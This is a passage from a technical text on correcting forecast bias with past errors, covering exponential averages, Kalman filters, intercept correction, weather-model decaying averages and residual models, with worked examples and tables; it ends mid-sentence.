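Exponential weights follow the rule given earlier, $c_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)c_{\text{old}} + \alpha e$. The newest error gets the weight $\alpha$, the one before it $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and so on. The squared weights sum to $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, so the equivalent number of errors is

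$$n = \frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.1 corresponds to an average of 19 errors, and 0.02 to an average of 99. After a sudden shift in the bias, a fraction $(1-\alpha)^k$ of the shift remains uncorrected once $k$ new errors have matured. Correcting half the shift takes about 7 errors with $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 34 with $\alpha = 0.02$. Long horizons add a further delay because errors take longer to mature.

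The table compares three schemes that are equally noisy when the errors are independent, each equivalent to about 90 errors.

| Weights | Shift left after 24 errors | After 48 | After 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, last 90 errors | 73% | 47% | 0% |
| Linear, last 120 errors | 64% | 36% | 6% |
| Exponential, $\alpha = 0.022$ | 59% | 34% | 14% |

Exponential weights react fastest at first, but the old level always keeps some influence on the average. They need less storage, because the system keeps one number per series and horizon instead of a window of past errors. The differences between the rows are small next to the effect of changing the equivalent number of errors from 90 to 20, so the memory of the average matters more than the shape of its weights.

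### Kalman filters

A Kalman filter is an algorithm for tracking a quantity that changes over time and can be observed only with noise. Here the hidden quantity is the current bias and each matured error is a noisy observation of it. The filter calculates the weight on each new error from two variances, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the variance $Q$ of the change in the bias from one step to the next. It also keeps a running variance $P$ that measures the uncertainty about the bias. For each new error, it

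1. increases $P$ by $Q$, because the bias may have moved;
2. calculates the weight $K = P/(P + \sigma^2)$;
3. moves the correction by $K(e - c)$ and reduces $P$ to $(1-K)P$.

If the bias never moves, $Q$ is zero. Starting from complete ignorance, the weights are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which reproduces the plain average of all errors so far. If the bias does move, $K$ settles at a constant and the filter becomes an exponential average, with

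$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1-\alpha} = \frac{Q}{\sigma^2}.$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.02 is therefore right for a bias whose typical change per step is about 2% of the standard deviation of the noise. A bias that jumps by a full standard deviation once every 100 steps, in a random direction, has $Q/\sigma^2 = 0.01$, so $\alpha$ should be about 0.095.

The filter's main advantages over a fixed $\alpha$ are that it adapts quickly at the start and gives more weight to the first error after a gap in the data, because $P$ has grown during the gap. The user still has to supply $Q$ and $\sigma^2$, and a poor guess at their ratio is as bad as a poor $\alpha$.

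### When errors resemble the ones before them

So far, only a lasting bias has made past errors useful. They can also help when the average error is zero, provided neighbouring errors are correlated. Let the correlation be $\rho$ and add a fraction $\gamma$ of the last error to the next forecast. The mean squared error becomes

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - 2\gamma\rho + \gamma^2\right).$$

Adding the whole last error ($\gamma = 1$) gives a mean squared error of $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is lower than the uncorrected $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho > 1/2$. Adding half of it helps whenever $\rho > 1/4$. The best fraction is $\gamma = \rho$, which reduces the mean squared error by a proportion $\rho^2$.

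At horizon $h$, the latest matured error is $h$ steps older than the outcome being forecast. If the correlation between errors fades geometrically with the time between them, it has fallen to $\rho^h$, and the greatest possible proportional reduction in mean squared error is $\rho^{2h}$. With $\rho = 0.9$, this is 81% at one step, 28% at six, 8% at twelve and under 1% at 24. At the same $\rho$, correcting by the whole last error reduces mean squared error only up to six steps ahead.

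A lasting bias doesn't fade in this way, so a careful correction treats the two separately. With $\hat{b}$ as a long average of the errors and $e_{\text{last}}$ as the latest one, it is

$$c = \hat{b} + \rho^h\left(e_{\text{last}} - \hat{b}\right).$$

At short horizons it follows the latest error, and at long ones it shrinks to the long-run average.

Correlation also changes the break-even point for a plain average. It makes the average noisier, but at short horizons it also makes the average useful for predicting the next departure. With $\sigma = 10$, $n = 20$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the break-even bias is about 2.0 one step ahead and about 3.7 at horizons long enough for the correlation to have died out.

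*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) applies the fractional correction to forecasts that are themselves averages of several forecasts. Its first example comes from Bates and Granger (1969), who combined two sets of monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles for 1953. The better of the two had a mean squared error of 188, and their average had 150. The combined forecast's errors had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next, and all eight errors from May to December were negative. Adding half of each month's error to the next forecast lowers the mean squared error to 103, a bigger improvement than combining the forecasts achieved. Adding the whole error gives about 128. Twelve months are weak evidence, but the ordering of half, whole and no correction agrees with the formula.

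Their main test uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists forecast the economy every quarter. It covers 1969 to mid-2025, or 1981 onwards for consumer prices. The table shows the root mean squared error of the corrected average forecast for the next quarter, relative to that of the uncorrected forecast, excluding 2020 to 2022. The third column of figures shows the correlation at which the formula above gives the value in the second column.

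| Series | Half the last error | Whole last error | Implied $\rho$ | Half the latest error already published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.24 | 1.15 |

The formula fits closely. Where the implied correlation is near one half, adding half the last error cuts the root mean squared error by about 15%, while adding the whole error barely reduces it. For consumer prices, the implied correlation is near one quarter, and at that level adding half the last error neither reduces nor increases the root mean squared error.

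The improvements shrink as the horizon grows. For real GDP, the best fixed fraction lowered the root mean squared error by 15% one quarter ahead, 7% two quarters ahead and 1% four quarters ahead. The best fraction also fell, from 0.5 to 0.2.

Only the last column of the table matters to a user, because the first two rely on an error that nobody knows in time. Economists fill in the survey in the middle of a quarter, when the latest official figures cover the quarter before, so they forecast the next quarter without knowing the error for the current one. When Liu and Vasnev used only errors that had already been published, adding half of the latest one made all four forecasts worse, and even the best fraction improved the unemployment forecast by just 1% and the others hardly at all. They also tried substituting the survey's own estimate of the current quarter for the missing outcome, which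 improved the unemployment forecast by 5% and the other three hardly at all.

Much of the correlation may come from overlapping horizons, which make the errors of even optimal forecasts move together in a way no correction can exploit. Each forecast's error here reflects two quarters of surprises, one of which it shares with the next forecast's error. If the series moves like a random walk, where each change is unpredictable, this overlap alone gives a correlation of exactly 0.5 between neighbouring errors and zero between errors further apart. Three of the four implied correlations are very close to 0.5, and little correlation is left two quarters apart.

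Liu and Vasnev still recommend a fraction near 0.5 as a practical default. Their survey results support it only where the last error is known before the next forecast comes out, as it is for many daily and hourly series.

The fraction can be estimated from past errors instead of fixed in advance, but estimating it adds noise. For real GDP, an estimated fraction lowered the root mean squared error by 10%, while a fixed fraction of 0.5 lowered it by 15%. Liu and Vasnev also simulated series of 120 errors whose persistence dropped sharply halfway through. Over the next 12 periods, the fixed fraction raised the mean squared error by 14%, and the estimated one, still based mostly on the old pattern, raised it by 35%. When persistence rose instead, both corrections improved the forecasts, though the fixed fraction improved them more.

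The pandemic had an even larger effect. With 2020 to 2022 included, adding half the last error raised the root mean squared error for unemployment by 16%, and adding the whole error raised it by 47%. This happened because a very large error in one quarter led to a large correction in the next, when that correction was no longer needed.

### Intercept correction in economics

Economists call their version of this adjustment intercept correction, because adding a constant to a forecast is equivalent to changing the intercept, the constant term, in the model's equation. Forecasting teams long made these corrections by judgement. In *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, Clements and Hendry (1996) worked out when they should help.

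Many economic models contain a long-run relationship, for example between wages and prices, and forecast a return to it after any disturbance. If the constant terms in the real economy suddenly change, a model that was correct until then keeps forecasting a return to a level that no longer exists, so it errs repeatedly in the same direction. The last error before the forecast contains the whole shift plus one period's random disturbance. Adding that error to the model's equation at every step ahead removes the bias completely but also adds the random disturbance. One step ahead, the error variance doubles, as the formula $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$ gives for $n = 1$, where $n$ is the number of errors averaged. Further ahead, it more than doubles because the same disturbance enters the forecast at every step.

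Clements and Hendry tested this on British wages, prices and unemployment. They fitted a model to data up to the end of 1979 and forecast the years to early 1993, a period in which the old relationship between the three broke down. They corrected the wage and price equations with either the last error or the average of the last four. The biases and standard deviations that they report imply these root mean squared errors for wages, in per cent:

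| Quarters ahead | Uncorrected | Last error added | Average of last four added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 |

For wage forecasts twelve quarters ahead, adding the last error cut the bias from 8.9% to 3.2% but raised the standard deviation of the errors from 3.7% to 12.2%. Adding the average of four recent errors left slightly more bias but much less noise, so it did better than adding only the last error at every horizon in the table. For price forecasts twelve quarters ahead, both corrections almost eliminated the bias but made the forecasts less accurate.

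Correcting only the first step avoids the build-up of noise, but the effect fades too soon to remove much of the long-range bias. After a constant adjustment made the errors for unemployment much larger, Clements and Hendry also tried halving the adjustment at each further step.

These adjustments go inside the model's equations, so each one carries through to all later steps. Someone who has only the finished forecasts must instead estimate a separate correction for each horizon from that horizon's errors. Kim and colleagues describe their corrector that learns from matured errors (errors in forecasts whose outcomes are now known) as intercept correction of this second kind.

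A shift is hard to recognise from one error. A one-off event such as a strike, or a mistake in a statistical office's first figure, can produce the same error as a lasting change. After a strike or a mistaken figure, adding the error to the next forecast makes that forecast wrong too, in the opposite direction. Castle, Clements and Hendry, in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, derive the biases and error variances of several adaptive methods under conditions that include measurement errors, one-off impulses and lasting shifts in level. A forecaster who uses an average has to wait for a second or third error to tell a lasting shift from the other causes, and a real shift goes partly uncorrected in the meantime.

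### Decaying averages in weather forecasting

Weather services use exponential weights under the name "decaying average". Cui, Toth and colleagues developed a version for American and Canadian ensemble forecasts and describe it in *The Trade-off in Bias Correction between Using the Latest Analysis/Modeling System* as an algorithm of the Kalman-filter type. It uses a fixed weight, so it corresponds to the filter after $K$ has settled.

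The procedure runs separately for every point on the map and every lead time, the weather services' term for the horizon. To correct a forecast on a given day, it starts with a plain average of the errors from 46 to 17 days earlier. It then updates that average once for each of the 16 days since, giving the new error a weight $w$ and the previous average $1 - w$. The plain average is a sensible starting value because an average that began at zero with a weight of 2% would need more than a month to reach half of a constant bias.

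Cui and colleagues tried weights of 1%, 2% and 10%, and 2% worked best for most regions and seasons. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2007) report in *Implementation of bias correction scheme on KMA's operational global ensemble prediction system* that the Korean weather service also found 2% best among the weights it tried. This agreement is useful for correcting daily weather forecasts, but 2% isn't a general default because the best weight depends on the ratio of drift to noise, which is different for forecasts of hourly electricity prices.

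The American test covered a year of forecasts for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about five kilometres up. Over the northern hemisphere, the correction reduced the root mean squared error of the ensemble's mean in the first week and increased it in the second. The break-even formula suggests that this happened because errors two weeks ahead are much noisier than errors two days ahead, so the bias must be larger for the same average to be worth adding. The newest error available is also two weeks old by the time a two-week forecast can be checked.

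Cui and colleagues compared the decaying average with an ideal correction, the average error over the 31 days centred on the day of the forecast. No real system could use this correction, since half of those errors lie in the future. The decaying average came close to the ideal in the first week but fell far short of it in the second. The gap in the second week overstates what a better average could gain, because the ideal correction includes the error it is correcting. Even with independent errors and no bias, including that error would lower the mean squared error by about 3%, and by more if the errors of neighbouring days are similar.

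A much longer record did help in the second week. Cui and colleagues also tested an older model that a research centre had kept unchanged and rerun over 25 years of past weather. Correcting the model by its average error over that archive lowered the root mean squared error at every lead time. But before correction, the old model's short-range errors were about 50% larger than the current model's, and even after correction it came close to the uncorrected current model only after day ten. The current model changed once or twice a year, so it could never build up such an archive.

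A short record of errors reflects only the weather that prevailed at the time. UCAR notes that a model's bias tends to depend on the weather regime, so the decaying average works best when the regime is stable. When a calm, cold spell gives way to mild westerly winds, the average still consists mostly of errors from the cold spell, and with a weight of 2% it stays that way for weeks.

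## Error patterns that one average cannot remove

An average correction moves every forecast in the same direction, even when the forecaster errs in opposite directions at different times. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 100 units every day, while demand averages 106 on weekdays and 91 at weekends. The forecast is on average 6 too low on weekdays and 9 too high at weekends, so the mean error is $(5 \times 6 - 2 \times 9)/7 = +1.7$. The systematic squared error, which comes from these regular misses rather than day-to-day noise, is $(5 \times 36 + 2 \times 81)/7 = 48.9$.

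Adding 1.7 to every forecast removes only $1.7^2 = 2.9$ of the 48.9, or 6%. This helps a little on weekdays, but at weekends the forecast becomes 101.7 and overshoots by 10.7 instead of 9. Almost all of the possible gain comes from the second term of the limit derived earlier, the variation with circumstances.

The simplest remedy is to keep two averages, one of weekday errors and one of weekend errors. This correction adds 6 to weekday forecasts and subtracts 9 from weekend forecasts, which removes all 48.9. However, each average is noisier because it uses fewer errors. Suppose the errors vary independently around their group's bias with variance $\sigma^2$, and $N$ past errors fall into $K$ groups in the same proportions as the future forecasts will. The noise then adds $K\sigma^2/N$ to the mean squared error. With $\sigma = 10$ and four weeks of records, the shop's options compare as follows.

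| Correction | Systematic error left | Noise added | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 0 | 148.9 |
| One average | 45.9 | 3.6 | 149.5 |
| Weekday and weekend averages | 0 | 7.1 | 107.1 |
| One average for each day of the week | 0 | 25.0 | 125.0 |

The single average makes the forecasts slightly worse. Seven averages, one for each day, do worse than two, one for weekdays and one for weekends, because Monday to Friday share the same bias and separating them only adds noise. Splitting an average into $K$ groups helps when the variance of the groups' biases exceeds $(K-1)\sigma^2/N$. Small groups also take longer to adjust after a shift, because 20 weekday errors cover four weeks but 20 weekend errors cover ten.

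### Bias that changes sign faster than the window

The shop's errors follow a weekly wave around zero. A 28-day average covers four complete waves, so it hardly changes. Shorter windows make the forecasts worse. If the shop adds yesterday's error to today's forecast, it adjusts Monday's forecast by Sunday's −9 and Saturday's by Friday's +6, both in the wrong direction. This raises the systematic squared error from 48.9 to 64.3, and a three-day average raises it to 78.6.

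Averaging errors from the same point in the cycle solves this if the cycle is known. But if the bias flips between +6 and −6 every two weeks for no visible reason, there is no basis for grouping the errors. A 28-day average stays at zero, and a 14-day average lags so much that it raises the systematic squared error from 36 to 53. A three-day average lowers it to 16 but adds 33 of squared error from noise.

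### Bias confined to rare events

Suppose the shop runs ten one-day promotions a year and sells 60 units more than forecast on each. In the plot, these appear as isolated spikes above the usual band of errors. They raise the year's mean error by only 1.6 units, but they add 99 to the mean squared error, twice as much as the weekly pattern does. A correction based on a 28-day average comes too late for the promotion and then adds 2.1 units to every forecast for the next four weeks, when it is no longer needed.

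The shop can correct this by keeping a separate average for promotion days and leaving those days out of the ordinary average. Even one past promotion is useful if the next one is similar, because the bias of 60 is much larger than the noise of 10. The shop must also know the promotion date in advance, so grouping days this way can't correct for unpredictable events such as a burst water main.

### Bias that depends on an interaction

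After correcting for weekdays and weekends, the shop's forecast may still have errors that depend on the combination of weather and day type. Suppose office workers shop nearby on wet weekdays, so sales are 6 above the forecast on those days and 6 below it on dry weekdays. At weekends, rain keeps families at home, so sales are 15 below the forecast on wet days and 15 above it on dry ones. If it rains on half of weekdays and half of weekend days, the mean error is zero for weekdays, weekends, wet days and dry days, but the mean squared systematic error is still 90.

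The shop's errors centre on zero when plotted against the day or the weather alone, though their spread may be suspiciously wide. The pattern shows up only when the plot against the weather marks weekdays and weekends in different colours, because one group rises where the other falls. Separate adjustments for rain and for weekends can't correct it. The shop needs four averages, one for each combination of weather and day type, just as a forecaster might group errors by both wind speed and direction.

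### Bias that grows with the forecast

Now suppose the shop forecasts sales of 50, 100 and 300 for three products and sells 10% more of each than forecast. The errors are 5, 10 and 30, and plotted against the forecasts, they lie on a sloping line through zero. Adding the average error of 15 makes the smallest forecast 10 too high and leaves the largest 15 too low. Multiplying every forecast by 1.1 corrects all three.

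Dividing total sales by total forecasts is a safer way to estimate this factor than averaging each product's ratio. If the shop adds a fourth product with a forecast of 2 and sales of 6, the average ratio jumps from 1.10 to 1.58, while the ratio of the totals barely changes, to 1.11.

A forecast can also exaggerate. Suppose a new manager knows that weekends are quieter but overstates the difference, forecasting 112 on weekdays and 82 at weekends. The errors are now −6 and +9, so in the plot they fall as the forecast rises. No single factor corrects both, but a straight line does:

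$$f_{\text{corrected}} = a + b f = 50 + 0.5f.$$

It turns 112 into 106 and 82 into 91 without using the day of the week. It could not improve the original forecast, which is always 100.

The line comes from the regression named after Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, already described as a test for bias. For example, *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied the test to American survey forecasts and found results very unfavourable to the inflation forecasts but generally much better for several other variables. Theil proposed using the fitted line as a correction in 1966. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, sets out the decomposition behind it. With means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$ between forecasts and outcomes,

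$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{(\mu_y - \mu_f)^2}_{\text{mean bias}} + \underbrace{(\sigma_f - \rho\sigma_y)^2}_{\text{regression bias}} + \underbrace{(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_y^2}_{\text{random error}}.$$

The average correction removes the first term, the mean bias. The line, with $b = \rho\sigma_y/\sigma_f$ and $a = \mu_y - b\mu_f$, also removes the second term, the regression bias. For the manager's forecasts, the mean bias contributes 2.9 and the regression bias 45.9.

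Blanc also calculates how many past forecasts the line needs before it is likely to help. If forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed, the minimum is the random error divided by the sum of the two bias terms, rounded up, plus 3. With a random error of 100 and biases that add up to 5, the minimum is 23. This formula allows only for uncertainty in the slope, and including uncertainty in the intercept raises the minimum to 43.

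This correction has had mixed results. In one earlier study that Blanc reviews, it reduced the mean squared error of an expert's macroeconomic forecasts by nearly 25%, but in another it made survey forecasts worse for all four economic series tested. In Blanc's own test on corporate cash-flow forecasts, the estimated reduction was about 11% for series with a stable level and 9% for seasonal ones, with no improvement for series with a trend. Correcting the forecast change instead of the forecast level reduced the error for trending series by about 10%. On highly variable seasonal series, the correction raised the mean squared error by about 37%.

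*Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) points out that the line can also make forecasts worse when the bias changes, because it corrects biases that no longer apply. The paper suggests giving recent observations more weight.

### Correcting managers' adjustments to demand forecasts

Companies that forecast demand for many products often have managers adjust software forecasts, for instance before a promotion. The direction and size of the adjustment are known before the outcome, so a corrector can use both.

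Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected about 66,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer, of which managers had adjusted 19%. After upward adjustments, the median error was −9% of sales at the manufacturers and −39% at the retailer, so the forecasts were too high. After downward adjustments it was +2% and +4%. (The paper defines its percentage errors as forecast minus actual, but the signs in its results fit only the opposite convention.)

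Fildes and colleagues fitted separate regressions for upward and downward adjustments, predicting sales from the software's forecast and the adjustment. For the manufacturers, the weight was 0.45 on upward adjustments and 0.99 on downward ones. If managers raise a forecast from 100 to 120, the corrected forecast is about 108. If they lower it from 100 to 80, the corrected forecast is still about 80.

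The next table gives the mean absolute percentage error on later data not used for fitting. It includes a simpler rule, from work by Blattberg and Hoch, that halves every adjustment.

| Forecasts | Software alone | Managers' final forecast | Half the adjustment | Regression by direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
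| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

The regression is more accurate than the managers' forecasts in every row, but for the manufacturers' raised forecasts it is only about as accurate as the software. Halving every adjustment worsens the downward ones, which were already good. The retailer's bias was large partly because its staff often entered the amount they wanted to stock instead of the demand they expected. Correcting those figures would have removed the safety stock they included.

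Percentage errors make any method that lowers forecasts look better than it is, because a forecast can be too low by at most 100% of sales but too high by any amount. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, found that upward adjustments tend to go wrong when sales are low, and dividing by those low sales magnifies the errors.

Trapero, Fildes and Davydenko (2009), in *Non-Linear Identification of Judgmental Forecasts Effects at SKU-Level*, tested the same kind of regression on data from a maker of household products, but also divided each error by the standard deviation of the product's sales. The table covers the 360 adjusted forecasts in their held-out data. The last column is calculated from their reported means and standard deviations of the absolute errors.

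| Forecast | Absolute percentage error | Absolute scaled error | Squared scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 39.0% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| Managers' final forecast | 30.7% | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Half the adjustment | 32.0% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Regression by direction | 28.1% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Weight that depends on size | 27.5% | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The regression by direction is no better than the managers on absolute scaled error. It is 15% better on squared error, which the regression minimises, but halving every adjustment gives the same improvement. Both methods gain mainly by shrinking a few very large upward adjustments.

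The method in the last row gives upward adjustments less weight as they get larger, from about 0.92 at one standard deviation to about 0.27 at five. Davydenko and colleagues found a similar curve when they plotted errors against adjustments. Most products had too few forecasts to show the curve individually, so they pooled all products after dividing each one's errors and adjustments by the software's average absolute error for that product. Correcting forecasts with this curve reduced absolute error in held-out data by roughly 10%. Both studies appear to use the same company's records, so their agreement isn't independent support, although Trapero and colleagues kept only 91 of the company's 413 products.

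In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. They confirm that upward adjustments are more likely to do harm, and report that a procedure for removing bias improved the adjusted forecasts. In daily use, such a correction can change the behaviour it relies on. For example, managers who learn that a rule halves their upward adjustments may start doubling them.

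### Why groups do not scale

Two groups were enough for the shop's weekly pattern, and four for its interaction with rain. But suppose the shop is open around the clock and forecasts every hour, and the bias may depend on the month, the day of the week and the hour. That makes $12 \times 7 \times 24 = 2{,}016$ groups. After three months, about three quarters of them are empty. After a full year of 8,760 hours, each group holds only four or five errors, and the noise in the group averages adds 23% of $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error. Once January ends, the average for nine o'clock on January Mondays gets no new errors for eleven months. Splitting the groups again by promotion and by five bands of temperature gives 20,160 groups, so more than half must still be empty after a year, which supplies only 8,760 errors.

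One way to use such small groups is to move each group's average partway towards a broader one, such as the average for that hour on all days. If the true biases vary around the broader average with variance $\tau^2$, a group with $n$ errors should keep a fraction $n/(n + \sigma^2/\tau^2)$ of the difference between its average and the broader one. With $\sigma = 10$, $\tau = 5$ and $n = 4$, the fraction is one half.

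Another way is to estimate one effect for each month, one for each day and one for each hour, and add them up. This requires estimating 41 numbers instead of 2,016 and reduces the error added by noise from 23% of $\sigma^2$ to about 0.5%. But it assumes that the effect of the hour is the same every day, which is wrong for a shop that is busy at lunchtime on weekdays and in mid-afternoon on Saturdays. The shop could add a separate adjustment for each exception it notices. With ten or twenty conditions, though, there are too many possible combinations to check by hand, so the shop would have to train a residual model to find the useful ones from the data.

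## Fitting a second model to the errors

Building a residual model takes six steps.

1. Collect the base forecaster's past errors, using only outcomes from after its training data ended.
2. For each error, assemble the inputs $Z$ that were available at the forecast's origin.
3. Choose the target, either the difference $y - f$ or the ratio $y/f$.
4. Fit the model $g$ to the older errors and keep the newest ones to check it.
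5. When a new forecast arrives, compute $g(Z)$ from its inputs.
6. Add the result to the forecast, or multiply by it if the target is a ratio.

In pseudocode, with the difference as the target:

```
rows = []
for each past forecast f with origin s, horizon h, outcome y:
    if s >= end_of_base_training and s + h <= now:
        rows.add(inputs_known_at(s, h), y - f)

g = fit_regression(rows, loss = squared_error)

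corrected = f_new + g(inputs_known_at(now, h_new))
```

The condition `s + h <= now` leaves out errors that are not yet known. In a test on old data, "now" has to be the origin of the forecast being tested. Most systems also refit $g$ as new errors become known.

### Why the base's training errors mislead

A model's errors are typically smaller on its own training data than on new data. If a linear regression with $k$ coefficients is fitted to $N$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$, its mean squared error is about $\sigma^2(1 - k/N)$ on those observations and $\sigma^2(1 + k/N)$ on new ones. With $\sigma = 10$, 20 coefficients and 100 observations, the mean squared error is about 80 on the training data and 120 on new data.

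The training errors also have the wrong pattern for learning a correction. If the base model is linear and fitted by least squares, its training errors are exactly uncorrelated with every input, so a linear residual model with the same inputs gets coefficients of zero, however biased the base model later becomes. A flexible base model can remove even more of the pattern from its training errors. If the shop's forecaster has memorised the sales on each promotion day in its training data, its training errors on those days are close to zero. A residual model would then learn that promotions need no correction, even though the forecast for the next promotion may be 60 units too low.

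*One Step Closer to Ground Truth* trains its corrector on such errors. It freezes the base model before training the corrector and shares no parameters between the two, to guard against overfitting and leakage, but neither step makes the training errors resemble later ones. It also averages all the overlapping forecasts for each moment before computing the error, so the corrector learns from errors that differ from those of the single forecasts it has to correct.

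The problem is mildest when the base model is simple. *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* (Lian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the volatility (size of price movements) of five US shares and funds. The variance of the base model's errors was about 18% of the target's variance on training data and 26% on later data. But the base model had only four coefficients and at least 2,700 observations to learn from, so overfitting can explain almost none of that gap. A difference between the two periods is a more likely cause.

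When the base model is a black box, the archive of forecasts it issued is the best source of errors. Someone who can retrain the base model can also produce usable errors by training it on the first year, forecasting the next month, adding that month to the training data and repeating. The final base model will usually make slightly smaller errors than these because it is trained on all the data.

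### Choosing the inputs

Information that the base model never received helps the second model most. By the orthogonality argument, the base model's own inputs help only if it uses them badly, for instance because it has the wrong form or was trained for a different loss. The forecast itself, used as an input, lets the second model correct exaggerated forecasts, as the Mincer–Zarnowitz line does. Past errors let it adjust to a lasting shift, provided they were known when the forecast was made.

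Giving such information to the corrector can work better even when the base forecaster accepts it. Wang and colleagues tested both options on sales from the drugstore chain Rossmann. Adding known inputs such as promotions to the pretrained forecaster Moirai-2.0 raised its error from 21.4% to 31.1% of sales, while giving them to a corrector instead lowered the error to 11.8%. For another forecaster, Toto, adding the inputs directly barely changed the error, while the corrector cut it from 22.2% to 13.5%. The corrector learns how to use such inputs from the series being forecast, rather than from other series as a pretrained forecaster does.

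Every input must have the value that was available at the origin. If tomorrow's temperature affects the error, the input is the temperature forecast, not the temperature measured later. A model trained on measured temperatures will rely too heavily on the forecasts it later receives. Similarly, when a statistical office revises economic figures, the model needs the first published version.

Too many inputs make the model noisy, so some systems filter them first. Wang and colleagues keep a candidate only if its rank correlation with the still unexplained error is at least 0.05 in absolute value on held-out data, and if it isn't too similar to an input already chosen. That correlation threshold is low for a short record, because with 400 independent errors, about a third of irrelevant inputs would pass it by chance.

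### Difference or ratio

The second model can predict the difference between the outcome and the forecast if errors are about the same size at every forecast level, or the ratio of the two if errors grow with the forecast. Because individual ratios are erratic when forecasts are close to zero, Wang and colleagues divide the total outcome over the whole horizon by the total forecast and limit the result to between 0.3 and 3. They also fit an additive version and keep whichever does better on held-out data. Their single factor raises or lowers the whole forecast without changing its shape, which is enough for a shop that restocks once per horizon.

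A model that minimises the squared error of the ratio doesn't minimise the squared error of the forecast. The two are related by

$$(y - f g)^2 = f^2\left(\frac{y}{f} - g\right)^2,$$

so each observation needs the weight $f^2$ when squared forecast error is what matters. Logarithms of the ratio are better behaved, but they introduce a bias of their own. The average logarithm of the ratios 0.5 and 2 is zero, which translates back into a factor of 1, although the ratios average 1.25.

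### One model for each horizon or one for all

A separate model for each horizon can fit that horizon's own error pattern, but it learns from only one error per origin. A single model with the horizon as an input can use all the errors, and it works well when the pattern changes gradually from one horizon to the next. In a linear model, the horizon alone can only raise or lower the correction, so if hot weather matters more at long horizons, the model also needs the product of temperature and horizon as an input.

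Errors from the same forecast origin reflect the same unforeseen events, so they should all go in either the fitting set or the checking set. Otherwise the model can learn about an unexpected storm from some of that day's errors and appear to predict the others.

### Ridge regression, boosted trees and neural networks

Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, chooses $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_q$ to minimise

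$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(e_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{q}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{q}\beta_j^2.$$

If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has mean zero and variance 1, the penalty multiplies every ordinary least-squares coefficient by $n/(n+\lambda)$. This is the same kind of shrinkage that moved small groups towards a broader average. The penalty leaves out the intercept $\beta_0$, so as $\lambda$ grows, the correction approaches the plain average of the errors. Ridge regression can represent a curve or an interaction only if someone supplies the right input, such as squared temperature or the product of rain and weekend.

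Boosted trees can find thresholds and interactions without that help. A decision tree splits the errors repeatedly, for example by whether the temperature is above 25 degrees, and predicts the average error in each final group, called a leaf. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees. Wang and colleagues use 200 trees with at most four levels of splits and at least 20 errors in each leaf. They chose trees because the errors they study are concentrated in promotions and other special conditions, and because they can see which inputs the fitted model uses most.

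A minimum of 20 errors per leaf is reasonable when many products share a record. A single shop with ten promotions a year would need two years of data before a leaf could contain only promotion days. Trees can also miss a pure interaction. In the shop where rain raised weekday errors and lowered weekend ones, no first split on either input reduces the squared error, so the tree must split on one of them by chance before splitting on the other helps. Adding the combination of rain and weekend as a single input solves this.

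Trees and linear models also behave differently outside the range of past data. In a record heatwave, a tree model applies the same correction as on the hottest days in its training data, while a linear model extrapolates its fitted trend. Extrapolating may be more accurate, but it can also produce a correction far larger than any past error.

Neural networks can represent the widest range of patterns, including patterns over long sequences of past errors, but they easily fit noise when the record is short. Xie, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting*, use ridge regression for the dependable part of the correction and a small network for what the regression misses. They cap the network's corrections at limits set on held-out data. Another precaution is to start the network's last layer at zero, so that the corrected forecast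 equals the original until training changes it. *One Step Closer to Ground Truth* multiplies the predicted error by a factor below 1 and trains with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less influence than squared error does. The Huber loss makes the fit more stable but may leave some bias when large errors fall mostly on one side.

### When the model beats an average

The rule for splitting an average into groups also applies to a linear model, with coefficients in place of groups. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the unpredictable part of the error, and suppose a linear model with $p$ coefficients, including the intercept, has the right form. After learning from $n$ independent errors, the two corrections have approximate mean squared errors of

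$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{average:}\quad & \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}(E[e \mid Z]) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \\
\text{linear model:}\quad & \sigma^2 + \frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The model wins when

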